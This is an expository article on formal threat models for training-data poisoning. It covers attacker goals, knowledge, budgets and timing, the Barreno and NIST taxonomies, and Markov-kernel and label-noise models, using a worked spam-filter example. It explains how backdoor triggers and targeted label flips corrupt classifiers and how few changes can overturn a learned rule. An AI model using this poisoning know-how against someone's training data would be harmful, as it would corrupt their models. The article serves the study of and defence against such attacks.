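# Formal threat models for training-data poisoning: how corrupted training data are represented, and what the representations miss

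## What a poisoning threat model has to specify

Training-data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data used to train a machine-learning model. A spammer can poison a filter by sending it messages written to mislead its next round of training, and someone can poison image classifiers by adding doctored pictures to a public collection used to train them. The first known poisoning attack was in 2006 and misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned malware detectors, face-recognition systems and text classifiers.

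Whether a learner withstands poisoning depends on what the attacker can do. The attacker's influence ranges from none, if it controls no training data, to teaching the model almost anything, if it writes the entire training set. A threat model fixes a point between these extremes by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and when it acts. Theorems and experimental results about poisoning hold relative to a threat model.

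### The learning setting

Write X for the set of possible inputs and Y for the set of labels. The clean distribution P is the probability distribution over input-label pairs that the learner is meant to learn from. A learner is a procedure that takes a sample of n independent draws from P and returns a classifier f, a function from inputs to labels. Its quality is its risk, the expected loss on a fresh draw from P:

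R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the probability of an error.

The learner has access only to the sample, not to P, so it looks for a classifier that does well on the sample. This is sensible as long as training data and future data come from the same distribution, which *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls the stationarity assumption. Poisoning breaks this assumption by changing the training data, so the learner fits corrupted data while its risk is still an average over P.

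A small example gives these quantities definite values. A message either contains a link or does not, and it is either spam or legitimate, with these probabilities under P:

| | Legitimate | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Link | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The learner counts labels separately for messages with and without a link, and predicts the majority label in each group. On clean data, given enough messages, it classifies messages with a link as spam and all others as legitimate. It then errs on legitimate messages with a link and on spam without one, so its clean error is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. Only three other rules are possible. Classifying everything as spam, or everything as legitimate, gives an error of 0.50, and reversing the original rule gives 0.90, so an attacker can raise the clean error only to one of these two values.

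### Where corruption can enter

The distribution itself may be corrupted, in which case the learner receives independent draws from a corrupted distribution P̃ instead of P. Suppose a company buys its training messages from a supplier whose stream contains too many legitimate messages with links. Every message is a fair draw from that stream, but the stream's distribution differs from P.

An attacker may instead edit the finite sample after it is drawn. The edits can depend on one another and on everything else in the sample, so the n examples the learner receives need not be independent draws from any distribution, and P̃ may not exist. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* uses this as its strongest model, in which an adversary inspects the n clean points and replaces up to a fraction ε of them with arbitrary points.

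Some attackers corrupt the training process instead of the data. Vassilev and colleagues include attackers who modify the source code of the learning algorithm, for instance its random number generator, and attackers in federated learning (in which many clients jointly train one model) who send malicious updates to the central server. A limit on how much of the data may change does not constrain these attackers, because they do not change any of it.

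### The attacker's choices

A threat model first has to specify the attacker's goal. A vandal wants R(f) to be so high that the filter's owner switches it off. Another attacker cares about a single input. Barreno and colleagues describe a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first mails the filter a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words appear cannot distinguish the two, so correctly labeling the harmless message "legitimate" helps the pitch get through. A backdoor attacker wants errors only on inputs that carry a chosen pattern, such as a small sticker in a photograph. Risk is a poor measure of these last two attackers' success, though it works well for the vandal, because a single message, or a pattern that almost never occurs naturally, has almost no weight under P. The link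 example cannot express a truly single target either, because the filter treats all linked messages the same way, and they make up half of the mail.

A threat model has to specify how much the attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the training data, the model's architecture and its training settings. A black-box attacker can at most query the model and see its answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and may for example know the architecture but not the parameters. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and often part or all of the training set. They would rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate one, as is common in computer security.

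The changes an attacker can make to an example matter as much as the number of examples it can reach. Take 100 messages in exact proportion to P. Of the 50 without a link, 45 are legitimate and 5 are spam; of the 50 with a link, 5 are legitimate and 45 are spam. To get linked spam through, the attacker needs legitimate labels to outnumber spam labels among the linked messages.

- Altering labels takes 21 changes, which leave 24 spam labels against 26 legitimate ones.
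- Adding messages takes 41 new legitimate messages with links.
- Deleting messages takes the removal of 41 linked spam messages.
- Altering inputs, by inserting links into legitimate messages or stripping them from spam, also takes 41 edits. It buys more, though. Each edit moves a message from one group to the other, so the majority among messages without links tips over at the same moment, and the error on P goes to 0.90. The other three attacks stop at 0.50.

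A budget limits the corruption. It can be a share of the data, a count of examples or an average amount of change (for example, a limit on the mean number of words changed per message). The 41 added messages are 41% of the clean sample but only 29% of the 141 messages on which the learner trains, so a percentage is ambiguous unless its denominator is stated. A fixed count also becomes a smaller share as the data grow. In a million messages with the same proportions, 21 changed labels achieve nothing, and the attacker needs 200,001.

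A threat model also has to specify whether the attacker acts before or after the sample is drawn. Suppose the budget is 1% and the sample has 100 messages. If the attacker has to commit to a corrupted distribution before the draw, each message is corrupt with probability 0.01, and the sample contains no corrupt messages with probability about 0.37. An attacker who acts after the draw can edit exactly one message and chooses the one where the edit does the most harm.

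### The Barreno and NIST taxonomies

Much of this vocabulary goes back to a group at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified attacks on learning systems along three axes. Influence separates causative attacks (poisoning), which alter training through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which only probe or exploit a finished model. Specificity is a continuous scale from targeted to indiscriminate. Security violation separates integrity attacks, in which something hostile passes as harmless, from availability attacks. The group's definition of availability attacks later changed. In 2006 the term covered attacks that caused so many errors, both false positives and false negatives, that the system became unusable. By 2010 it meant denial of service, usually through false alarms on legitimate input.

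The 2010 paper also turned the scheme into a game. The defender picks a learning procedure. The attacker picks one procedure that sets the training distribution and another that sets the distribution of future inputs. The training sample is then drawn, and the defender's procedure turns it into a classifier. The attacker's choice of future inputs may depend on the sample and the classifier, but the poisoning is in place before the draw. Causative attacks in this game therefore act on the distribution, although Barreno and colleagues allow the attacker's influence to range from full control of some examples to a slight bias in how the data arise.

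The current NIST taxonomy, which Vassilev and colleagues published in March 2025, classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning at which they strike and by the attacker's objectives, capabilities and knowledge. (Generative models have a taxonomy of their own in the same document.) Its objectives are availability, integrity and privacy. It divides poisoning into four classes:

- availability poisoning, which degrades the model on all inputs;
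- targeted poisoning, which changes the prediction on a few chosen samples;
- backdoor poisoning, for which the attacker has to control test inputs as well as training data, since the pattern must appear in both;
- model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters directly.

One of the six attacker capabilities that Vassilev and colleagues list, the "label limit," is a restriction. Under it, the attacker supplies examples but someone else labels them, as when antivirus software labels files that strangers submit.

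NIST's dimensions do not include the size of the attacker's budget or the order of moves, although white-box knowledge of the training data implies that the attacker has already seen the sample. The taxonomy also does not rank the threats, and Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) object that NIST leaves this to the system's owner. *FRAME*, their method for assessing risks to a particular system, uses a questionnaire that applies to one kind of attacker at a time, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider, because each has different access.

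Two recent papers specify every choice, but in very different ways. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers, while *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary.

| Choice | Xu and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
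|---|---|---|
| Goal | Move one test image into one chosen wrong class and leave other predictions intact | Give one test point the label that the attacker wants |
| Knowledge | Clean training set, architecture, training scheme, presence of the target in the test set | Only the family of classifiers from which the learner chooses |
| Capability | Replace training images with imperceptibly altered copies under the same labels | Change labels and nothing else |
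| Budget | A share of the training set, usually 1% | A count: the fewest label changes that suffice |
| Timing | After the sample exists | After the sample exists |

Gupta and colleagues present their model as a case of the causative targeted attack of 2010, but their attacker acts after the training data are drawn, while the attacker in the original game acts before. The two attackers therefore differ in power despite the shared name. Gupta and colleagues' attacker may need to change only a few labels. In a set of thousands of handwritten digits, changing two labels from 0 to 4 was enough to make a linear classifier read a test image of a 0 as a 4.

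A threat model can still be too loose with all five rows filled in. Xu and colleagues took 100 photographs of planes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection in ten classes, and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes with a 1% budget. Over eight trials per attack, the average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials. "One target" therefore covers both easy and hard targets, and the success rate depends heavily on who picks the target. Xu and colleagues advise judging attacks by the hardest targets, but a model's owner has at least as much reason to worry about the easiest.

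### Random and adversarial corruption

Data can also be corrupted without an adversary, as when annotators make mistakes or sensors fail. A random corruption model represents such errors as one fixed process, in general a Markov kernel, which assigns to each clean data point a probability distribution over corrupted points. Once the process is fixed, the learner's expected risk is a single number. If the process is also known, the learner can often cancel its effects, which is why *Introduction to Robust Statistics* treats such errors as the easier case and calls the assumption behind them too optimistic for many applications.

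An adversarial model replaces the fixed corruption process with a permitted set of all corruptions within the budget. The learner must commit to one procedure, which is scored by the highest expected risk that any corruption in the set can cause. This score also bounds the expected risk from accidental corruption that stays within the set, though it may overstate that risk.

Random and adversarial label flips can have very different effects, as the 100 messages show. If every label flips independently with probability 0.21, about 21 labels flip. The linked messages end up with roughly 37 spam labels and 13 legitimate ones, so the filter's rule doesn't change. An adversary with the same 21 flips uses all of them on linked spam, which is enough to overturn the rule.

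### Total variation distance and couplings

Defining the permitted set for a corrupted distribution requires a measure of how far P̃ is from P. The usual measure is total variation distance, the smallest share of probability mass that must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a finite set of outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between each outcome's probabilities under P and P̃.

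Let P̃ agree with P on messages without links, but assign probability 0.40 to linked spam and 0.10 to linked legitimate messages. Two entries differ by 0.05 each, so the distance is ½(0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. This is also the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under P and P̃. The event "linked spam" reaches this maximum, with probability 0.45 under P and 0.40 under P̃.

A coupling of P and P̃ is a joint distribution over pairs of messages, one clean and one corrupted, in which the clean message follows P and the corrupted message follows P̃. Total variation distance is also the smallest probability, over all such couplings, that the two messages differ. If the messages are independent, they differ with probability 0.61. Another coupling draws a clean message and leaves it unchanged, except that linked spam becomes linked legitimate mail one time in nine. The messages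 then differ with probability 0.45 × 1/9 = 0.05, the smallest value any coupling can achieve.

A budget of 0.05 in total variation lets an attacker alter one message in twenty, on average, in any way it likes. The distance does not depend on how much each message changes. Deleting one link uses as much of the budget as rewriting the whole text, and retouching a photograph imperceptibly uses as much as replacing it with noise.

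## Corruption as a random channel acting on the data distribution

Total variation distance measures only how far P̃ is from P. A Markov kernel κ describes the process that turns P into P̃. It assigns each message z a distribution κ(z, ·), from which the corrupted version of z is drawn. The draw may return z unchanged. Information theorists call κ a channel, whose input is the clean message and whose output is the possibly corrupted one.

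### Kernels as matrices and as integrals

If there are finitely many possible data points, P is a column of probabilities and a kernel is a matrix K. Each column of K belongs to one clean point and lists the probability of each point it can become, so each column sums to 1. The corrupted distribution is the product P̃ = KP. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) uses this notation and treats label noise, missing labels and partial labels as matrices of this kind.

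Suppose a careless annotator flips every label in the spam example with probability 0.2. The matrix is then:

| Corrupted message | From: no link, legitimate | From: no link, spam | From: link, legitimate | From: link, spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link, legitimate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| No link, spam | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Link, legitimate | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Link, spam | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

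Legitimate messages without a link get the corrupted probability 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.37, and the other cells follow in the same way:

| | Legitimate | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Link | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Each cell has moved by 0.08, so the total variation distance from P is ½(4 × 0.08) = 0.16. This is less than the 20% of mail that the annotator mislabels because some flips cancel. Messages without links that flip from legitimate to spam make up 9% of all mail, and those that flip the other way make up 1%, for a net change of 8%. Messages with links have the same net change in the opposite direction. The majority label in each group stays the same, so a learner with enough data still learns the original rule, and its clean error stays at 0.10.

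For images and other continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. For every event A,

P̃(A) = ∫ κ(z, A) P(dz),

where κ(z, A) is the probability that the clean point z turns into a point in A. Two conditions make κ a Markov kernel: κ(z, ·) has to be a probability distribution for every z, and κ(z, A) has to be a measurable function of z for every A, so that the integral makes sense. The rest of this section writes κP for the distribution that results.

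Deliberate attacks also fit this form. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) try to repair image classifiers already trained on corrupted data, and they represent both label noise and backdoors as kernels. Their backdoor kernel κ replaces an image x with ρ(x), the same image with a trigger stamped on it, and sets its label to the attacker's chosen class, whatever the original label y was. The attack affects a share η of the data, so the training distribution is (1 − η)P + ηκP. A single kernel can produce this mixture by leaving each point alone with probability 1 − η and applying κ otherwise. The careless annotator corresponds to η = 0.2 and a κ that always flips the label.

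Kernels can be chained. If a second annotator reviews the first one's labels with the same error rate, the combined matrix is the product of the two matrices, and a label ends up wrong with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

No kernel can increase the total variation distance between two distributions. Corruption hurts a learner by reducing this distance, which makes different clean distributions harder to tell apart. Let Q be the spam distribution P with all labels reversed. P and Q are 0.80 apart before the annotator's flips and 0.48 apart after them. With a flip probability of 0.5, both would become uniform, and no amount of data could separate them. Van Rooyen and Williamson measure how much corruption a kernel contains by its worst-case shrinkage factor, which is 1 for an invertible function and 0 for a kernel that sends every point to the same distribution. For the annotator's flips,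 considered as a kernel on labels alone, it is 0.6.

### What a kernel depends on and what it changes

The literature has dozens of names for corruption, many of them overlapping. Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2026), in *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*, sort the corruptions by the type of kernel behind them, meaning which parts of a clean example the kernel depends on and which parts it changes. Their main types are:

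- simple, where the kernel changes the input or the label and depends on that same part alone;
- 1-dependent, where it changes one part and depends only on the other;
- 2-dependent, where it changes one part and depends on both;
- joint, where it changes both parts and depends on both.

A kernel that changes both parts but depends on only one of them counts as a special case of a joint kernel. Several familiar corruptions then fall into place:

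| Corruption | Depends on | Changes | Type | Spam example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute noise | Input | Input | Simple | A faulty parser misses one link in ten |
| Class-conditional noise | Label | Label | Simple | An annotator marks a fifth of all spam as legitimate and makes no other mistakes |
| Instance-dependent noise | Input | Label | 1-dependent | A script labels messages by whether they contain a link |
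| Adversarial noise | Input and label | Input | 2-dependent | A spammer strips the links from spam and leaves legitimate mail alone |
| Covariate shift | At least the input | At least the input | From simple up to a 2-dependent input kernel paired with a 1-dependent label kernel | The training stream has too many linked messages, with the usual share of spam among them |

Kernels of different types can cause covariate shift because its definition doesn't specify a mechanism. It requires only that the distribution of inputs changes while the label probabilities given the input stay the same. Most older taxonomies also classify corruptions by what stays fixed. Iacovissi and colleagues argue that such definitions overlap and don't show which corruptions are special cases of others. Sorting kernels by type does give a hierarchy, but it ranks only their structure, and a 2-dependent kernel does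 not necessarily do more damage than a simple one.

Iacovissi and colleagues seem to classify label noise by what the flip rate depends on, even when the kernel itself depends on more. In instance-dependent noise, as usually defined, labels flip with a probability that depends on the input. Flipping a label requires the old label, so the kernel must depend on both the input and the label. A kernel that depends only on the input would draw the new label without regard to the old one. Similarly, they list uniform random flips under kernels that depend on nothing, although the careless annotator's matrix depends on the clean label.

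Their worked example is a 2-dependent label corruption with no attacker. A court wants to predict who will reoffend, but the records only show who was rearrested. Suppose the police miss one in ten black reoffenders and one in five white reoffenders, and never arrest anyone who did not reoffend. If the four combinations of race and reoffending each make up 10/40 of the population, then black people who were rearrested make up 9/40 of the records and black people who were not make up 11/40. For white people, the shares are 8/40 and 12/40. The errors all go in one direction, so none cancel, and the share of wrong records and the total variation distance are both 0.075.

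Iacovissi and colleagues change the input and the label together by pairing an input kernel with a label kernel, an operation they call superposition. For finite sets, superposition is the Kronecker product of the two matrices. The annotator's 4 by 4 matrix, for example, is the product of a 2 by 2 identity matrix for links and a 2 by 2 flip matrix for labels. Each kernel can depend on the input, the label or both, which makes nine pairings. Two drop out because both kernels would depend on the same single part of the example, leaving the other part with no influence. Iacovissi and colleagues call the remaining seven the one-step joint corruptions.

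In a superposition, the new input and the new label are drawn independently once the clean example is fixed. Many of the attacks a poisoner would want to use break this condition. For example, an attacker might turn each message into a linked legitimate one with probability 0.1 and otherwise leave it alone. Unlinked spam then gains both a link and a legitimate label or neither, which independent draws cannot reproduce. A backdoor that affects only a share of the data has the same structure. Iacovissi and colleagues put all such kernels into one large remaining class, the non-factorised joint corruptions, which their taxonomy does not subdivide.

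### Some kernel links any two distributions

The taxonomy is exhaustive when it includes the non-factorised class. Iacovissi and colleagues prove that for any clean distribution P and any corrupted distribution P̃ on the same kind of data, some kernel in the taxonomy turns P into P̃ (their Proposition 17).

The proof uses couplings. Given a kernel κ that turns P into P̃, draw a clean point z from P and then a corrupted point from κ(z, ·). The joint distribution of the pair is a coupling of P and P̃. Conversely, given any coupling of P and P̃, the conditional distribution of the corrupted point given the clean one is a Markov kernel that turns P into P̃. For finite sets, this conditional distribution is found by dividing each joint probability by the probability of the clean point. In the careless annotator's coupling, the pair "legitimate without a link, then spam without a link" has probability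 0.09, and dividing by the clean probability 0.45 gives back the matrix entry 0.2. Couplings and kernels correspond one to one, except on a set of clean points with probability zero, where the kernel is arbitrary. At least one coupling always exists, since the clean and corrupted points can be independent. Under the corresponding kernel, the corrupted message is drawn from P̃ regardless of the clean one.

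The independent coupling shows that Markov kernels can express every change of distribution, so assuming that an attacker "applies a Markov kernel" does not restrict how the distribution can change. One kernel reverses every label, which raises the clean error in the spam example to 0.90. Another replaces every email with the same message. A threat model therefore has to specify which kernels the attacker may use.

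Limiting the type of kernel isn't enough, because an attacker confined to labels, though unable to change the share of linked messages, can still reverse every label. The size of the change also needs a limit, which can apply to each message or to the average over all mail. If the attacker may alter any given message with probability at most 0.21, at least 79% of linked spam stays unchanged, a mass of about 0.36, while linked legitimate mail can grow to at most 0.05 + 0.21 × 0.95, or about 0.25. Linked messages keep their spam majority, unlinked ones keep their legitimate majority by symmetry, and the learned rule does not change. If the attacker may instead alter 21% of the mail on average, it can concentrate all the changes on linked spam and overturn the rule, as the adversary with 21 flips did.

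Exhaustiveness concerns existence only. Usually many kernels lead from P to the same P̃, and Iacovissi and colleagues point out that their definition of corruption does not identify one of them. All of the following turn the clean spam distribution into the one with cells 0.37, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.37:

- An annotator flips every label with probability 0.2, which changes 20% of messages.
- An annotator flips only legitimate labels on unlinked messages and spam labels on linked ones, each with probability 8/45, which changes 16%.
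- A parser gets all labels right but adds or drops the link with probability 0.2, which changes 20%. (This works because P is symmetric.)
- Someone discards each message and draws a fresh one from P̃, which changes 65.4%.

The 16% equals the total variation distance between P and P̃, so no kernel can turn P into P̃ with fewer changes. A learner trained on draws from P̃ produces the same classifier in all four cases, and only the set of reachable distributions matters for its clean error. The choice of kernel does matter to an investigator, but even someone who knew P and P̃ exactly could not tell whether the labels or the links had been tampered with.

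### Selection bias and mutually contaminated distributions

Some well-known corruptions do not act on P through a Markov kernel as their usual definitions have it. Selection bias is one. Its classical definition reweights the clean distribution,

P̃(A) = ∫ over A of α(z) P(dz),

where α is a bounded weight. Suppose an attacker deletes half of all linked spam. What remains has total mass 0.775 and has to be rescaled to 1, so α is 0.5/0.775 = 0.645 for linked spam and 1/0.775 = 1.29 for everything else. As a matrix, this operation has the weights on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its columns sum to 0.645 and 1.29, not to 1, so it is not a Markov kernel. Iacovissi and colleagues show that only α = 1 everywhere, which is no selection at all, passes the test.

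Deletion removes a message rather than turning it into another one, and the rescaling depends on how much of the mail survives, which depends on P. If all the mail were linked spam, the weights above would give a total probability of 0.645 instead of 1, and new weights would be needed. A Markov kernel, however, is the same for every P.

By the exhaustiveness result, some Markov kernel still maps P to this P̃. One such kernel rewrites about 35% of linked spam as other kinds of message, and nine out of eleven of the rewritten messages become unlinked legitimate mail. This kernel produces the right distribution, but the attacker only deleted messages and rewrote none. The budget also changes, from the 22.5% of mail that the attacker deleted to the 16% that the kernel rewrites.

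Selection bias also has a probabilistic definition, in which a hidden variable S decides whether an example enters the training set, and the training distribution is P conditional on S = 1. Iacovissi and colleagues do find a Markovian representation for this version. One kernel draws S independently of the clean example, and a second draws an example from the biased distribution for that value of S. The representation is rather trivial, since the corrupted example does not depend on the clean one. They also show that it need not satisfy the classical requirement that every corrupted example be possible under P. Iacovissi and colleagues advise against using the two definitions interchangeably, as textbook treatments do.

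Mutually contaminated distributions raise a related problem. In this model each corrupted class is a mixture of clean classes. A user's spam folder might hold 80% real spam and 20% legitimate mail, so that 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of its messages contain links, compared with 90% of real spam. The model covers learning from positive and unlabelled data, where one "class" is in fact a mixture of both. Its general form is

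P̃(x | corrupted label m) = Σ over k of π(m, k) P(x | clean label k).

The mixing weights π(m, k) give the probability of each clean label given the corrupted one. For a message in the spam folder, they are the chances that it is spam or legitimate. A corruption kernel instead gives the probability of each corrupted label given the clean one. Converting between the two requires Bayes' rule and therefore the share of spam in the clean mail. If half the mail is spam and labels flip with probability 0.2, 80% of the spam folder is real spam. If a tenth of the mail is spam, the same flip rate makes that figure only 31%. So when P changes, fixed flip rates produce different mixing weights, and keeping the mixing weights fixed requires a different kernel. The definition also leaves the size of each corrupted class unspecified. Once the class sizes are fixed, P̃ is fully determined, and some kernel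 maps P to it.

Earlier work had treated class-conditional noise as a special case of mutual contamination. Iacovissi and colleagues object that the models can coincide for certain parameter values but are not comparable as originally defined. The disagreement is about how to describe the corruption and doesn't affect the learner's data, which depend only on P̃. It matters to a threat model because "the attacker flips a fifth of the labels" and "a fifth of the spam folder is legitimate" limit an attacker differently once P varies.

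### Corrupted data as a changed objective

A kernel also acts on functions. If g assigns a number to every data point, then κg assigns to each clean point the average of g over everything that point may turn into:

(κg)(z) = ∫ g(z̃) κ(z, dz̃).

For finite sets this is multiplication by the transposed matrix. Averaging g over corrupted data gives the same number as averaging κg over clean data, since the two calculations differ only in the order of integration. Let g be the loss of a classifier h. Then the risk of h on P̃ equals its risk on P under a changed loss. Iacovissi and colleagues prove this for bounded, non-negative losses and for every classifier, good or bad. Minimising both sides over the available classifiers gives an equality of Bayes risks. (Bayes risk here means the lowest risk within the learner's own class of classifiers. Elsewhere it often means the lowest risk of any classifier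 whatsoever.)

With the careless annotator, a right answer on a clean message has an expected loss of 0.2, because the label may flip and make it wrong, and a wrong answer has an expected loss of 0.8. The filter's rule is right on 90% of clean messages, so its average loss is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, which is exactly its error on P̃. If an attacker instead relabels half of all linked spam as legitimate, both answers have an expected loss of 0.5 on linked spam, so the filter's treatment of every linked message depends on the 5% of mail that is linked and legitimate.

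Corrupting labels changes only the loss, whether the flip rates are uniform or depend on the input. Corrupting inputs can have effects that no loss depending only on the answer and the label can reproduce. For example, the filter's rule and the rule that classifies everything as spam both classify a clean legitimate message with a link as spam, but their expected losses differ when the parser adds or drops a link with probability 0.2. The filter's rule is correct when the link is dropped, so its expected loss is 0.8. The constant rule is wrong either way, so its expected loss is 1.

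The parser has in effect changed the classifiers. On clean mail, the filter's rule behaves like a random rule that gives the original answer with probability 0.8 and the opposite answer with probability 0.2. The two constant rules are unchanged. Iacovissi and colleagues prove more generally, for most of their joint types, that a problem with corrupted inputs has the same Bayes risk as a clean problem with a changed loss and a changed class of classifiers, and the two changes usually cannot be separated. They also construct a small neural network for which a corrected loss, the standard remedy for label noise, fails when the inputs are corrupted.

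These equalities are seriously incomplete as an account of poisoning because they concern the risk on P̃, while the victim cares about the risk on P. Suppose an attacker relabels all spam as legitimate. A filter that calls everything legitimate then makes no errors on the corrupted data, so the Bayes risk falls from 0.10 to 0, but the filter's clean error is 0.50. A low Bayes risk on corrupted data therefore does not imply a low error on clean data. The equalities are useful for identifying the objective an attacker has induced the learner to minimise, but only when κ is known. Iacovissi and colleagues assume this knowledge throughout and note that estimating kernels from corrupted data is still an open problem in general.

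### One kernel applied to each example separately

The descriptions above cover a single example. Extending them to a training set of n examples requires an easily missed assumption, that the learner receives n independent draws from P̃. Under this assumption, the same kernel acts on every example, and each example is corrupted independently of the others. Van Rooyen and Williamson write the corrupted sample as a draw from the product distribution P̃ⁿ, and Mozafari and colleagues state that their training set consists of independent draws from the mixture.

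The assumption that examples are identically distributed is easy to relax. Van Rooyen and Williamson also consider samples in which some examples are clean, some slightly noisy and some very noisy, each group with its own kernel. The examples remain independent, and the bounds on the learner's error still hold with adjusted constants.

Independence is harder to give up, and it protects the learner considerably. If the careless annotator labels a training set with 50 linked messages, each linked message has a legitimate label with probability 0.26. Because the labels are independent, the chance that legitimate labels outnumber spam labels among these messages is less than one in ten thousand.

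Even with independent draws, P̃ does not determine what a particular network learns, because that also depends on sampling and imperfect optimisation, which the results of Iacovissi and colleagues leave out. Mozafari and colleagues describe a difference between random label flips and backdoor triggers that arises from these factors. A large network can fit random flips only by memorising the affected images one by one, but it learns a trigger as a regular pattern and applies it to new images.

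An attacker who edits a finished dataset has no reason to treat its examples independently. For example, Xu and colleagues describe an attacker who alters images but not their labels. This resembles the "adversarial noise" in the table above, but the attacker chooses the alterations based on the whole training set. A kernel can represent this attack only if it acts on entire samples instead of single examples.

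## Label corruption, from random flips to chosen flips

Much of the theory of corrupted training data concerns kernels that change labels and leave inputs alone. With two classes, such a kernel comes down to two functions: ρ_spam(x), the probability that a spam message x ends up labelled legitimate, and ρ_legit(x), the probability of the opposite flip. Let s(x) be the clean probability that a message like x is spam. In the training data, such a message carries a spam label with probability

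s̃(x) = (1 − ρ_spam(x)) s(x) + ρ_legit(x) (1 − s(x)).

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, use this formula to work out when a learner can trust noisy labels. The standard noise models restrict the two functions to different degrees:

| Model | Permitted flips | Best classifier on the noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | One rate σ < ½ for every label | Also best on clean data |
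| Class-conditional noise | Two constants, ρ_spam + ρ_legit < 1 | May be wrong, but two known rates are enough to repair it |
| Massart noise | ρ_spam(x) = ρ_legit(x) = ρ(x) ≤ b < ½ | Also best on clean data, if the learner can choose any classifier |
| Instance-dependent noise | Any functions with ρ_spam(x) + ρ_legit(x) < 1 | May be wrong |
| Agnostic or adversarial label noise | Anything that flips at most a share ν of all labels | Clean error at most 2ν above the best |

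Menon and colleagues use "instance-dependent" only for noise in which a message's label is equally likely to flip whichever label it has, while most work from 2026 uses the term in the broad sense given in the table.

### One rate for every label

Angluin and Laird proposed random classification noise in 1988. Every label flips independently with the same probability σ, as with the careless annotator. The calculation behind the filter's error of 0.26 on that annotator's labels gives any classifier f an observed error of

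R̃(f) = (1 − σ)R(f) + σ(1 − R(f)) = σ + (1 − 2σ)R(f).

Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that the noise preserves the ranking of all classifiers, because the observed error increases with R(f). This holds even if no classifier is perfect. At σ = 0.2, the spam filter's four possible rules, with clean errors of 0.10, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90, have observed errors of 0.26, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.74. A learner that picks the rule with the lowest observed error finds the best one without knowing σ.

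It does need more data, because the gaps between classifiers shrink by the factor 1 − 2σ. If the learner chooses among H classifiers, Angluin and Laird's bound says that

n ≥ 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2σ)²)

examples are enough to get within ε of the best clean error with probability at least 1 − δ. (They assume that one of the classifiers is perfect, but the argument also works for the best of an imperfect lot.) With the filter's four rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,015 messages without noise, 2,820 at σ = 0.2 and 101,500 at σ = 0.45. An upper bound on σ is enough to plan the sample.

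All this assumes a learner that minimises the number of errors, which can be computationally infeasible. Diochnos gives the example of rules that require every feature on some list to be present. Finding the rule of this kind with the fewest errors is NP-hard, although another method learns such rules efficiently. Practical learners usually minimise a convex loss instead, and the guarantee can then fail. Menon and colleagues cite Long and Servedio's 2008 result that even uniform random flips can reduce linear classifiers trained with common convex losses to little better than guessing.

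### Rates that depend on the label or the message

Class-conditional noise has a separate rate for each label, and the formula for s̃ becomes

s̃(x) = ρ_legit + (1 − ρ_spam − ρ_legit) s(x).

Messages keep their order from least to most spam-like, but the cut-off between the classes moves from ½ to (1 + ρ_legit − ρ_spam)/2. Suppose an annotator marks 60% of all spam as legitimate and makes no other mistakes. Then 36% of linked messages and 4% of unlinked ones carry a spam label. A learner that predicts the more common label in each group classifies every message as legitimate, although a cut-off of 0.2 would still separate the two groups.

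Under Massart noise the rate varies from message to message but is the same for both labels. This gives

2s̃(x) − 1 = (1 − 2ρ(x)) (2s(x) − 1),

and since the first factor is positive, the majority label never changes. Menon and colleagues also bound the damage from imperfect learning: a classifier's clean error exceeds the best possible by at most 1/(1 − 2b) times the corresponding excess on noisy data. With b = 0.2, an observed excess of 0.06 means a clean excess of at most 0.10.

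The learner must be free to choose any classifier, though. Suppose 55% of mail has no link, the spam rates are as before (10% without a link, 90% with one), and the filter must treat all mail alike. On clean data, its best choice is to call everything legitimate, with an error of 0.46. If annotators flip 40% of the labels on unlinked mail and none on linked mail, 64% of all labels are "spam", and the filter switches to calling everything spam, which has an error of 0.54 on clean data.

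The result also depends on the cut-off of ½. A cautious owner might instead block only messages that are more than 80% likely to be spam. On clean data, linked mail is 90% spam, so the filter blocks it. After uniform flips at a rate of 0.2, only 74% of linked mail is labelled spam, so the filter blocks nothing. Menon and colleagues show that a cut-off of t on clean data corresponds to t + ρ(x)(1 − 2t) on noisy data. Here that is 0.68, but the owner can't compute it without knowing the flip rate. Even the mildest noise model is therefore harmless only when both kinds of error are equally serious.

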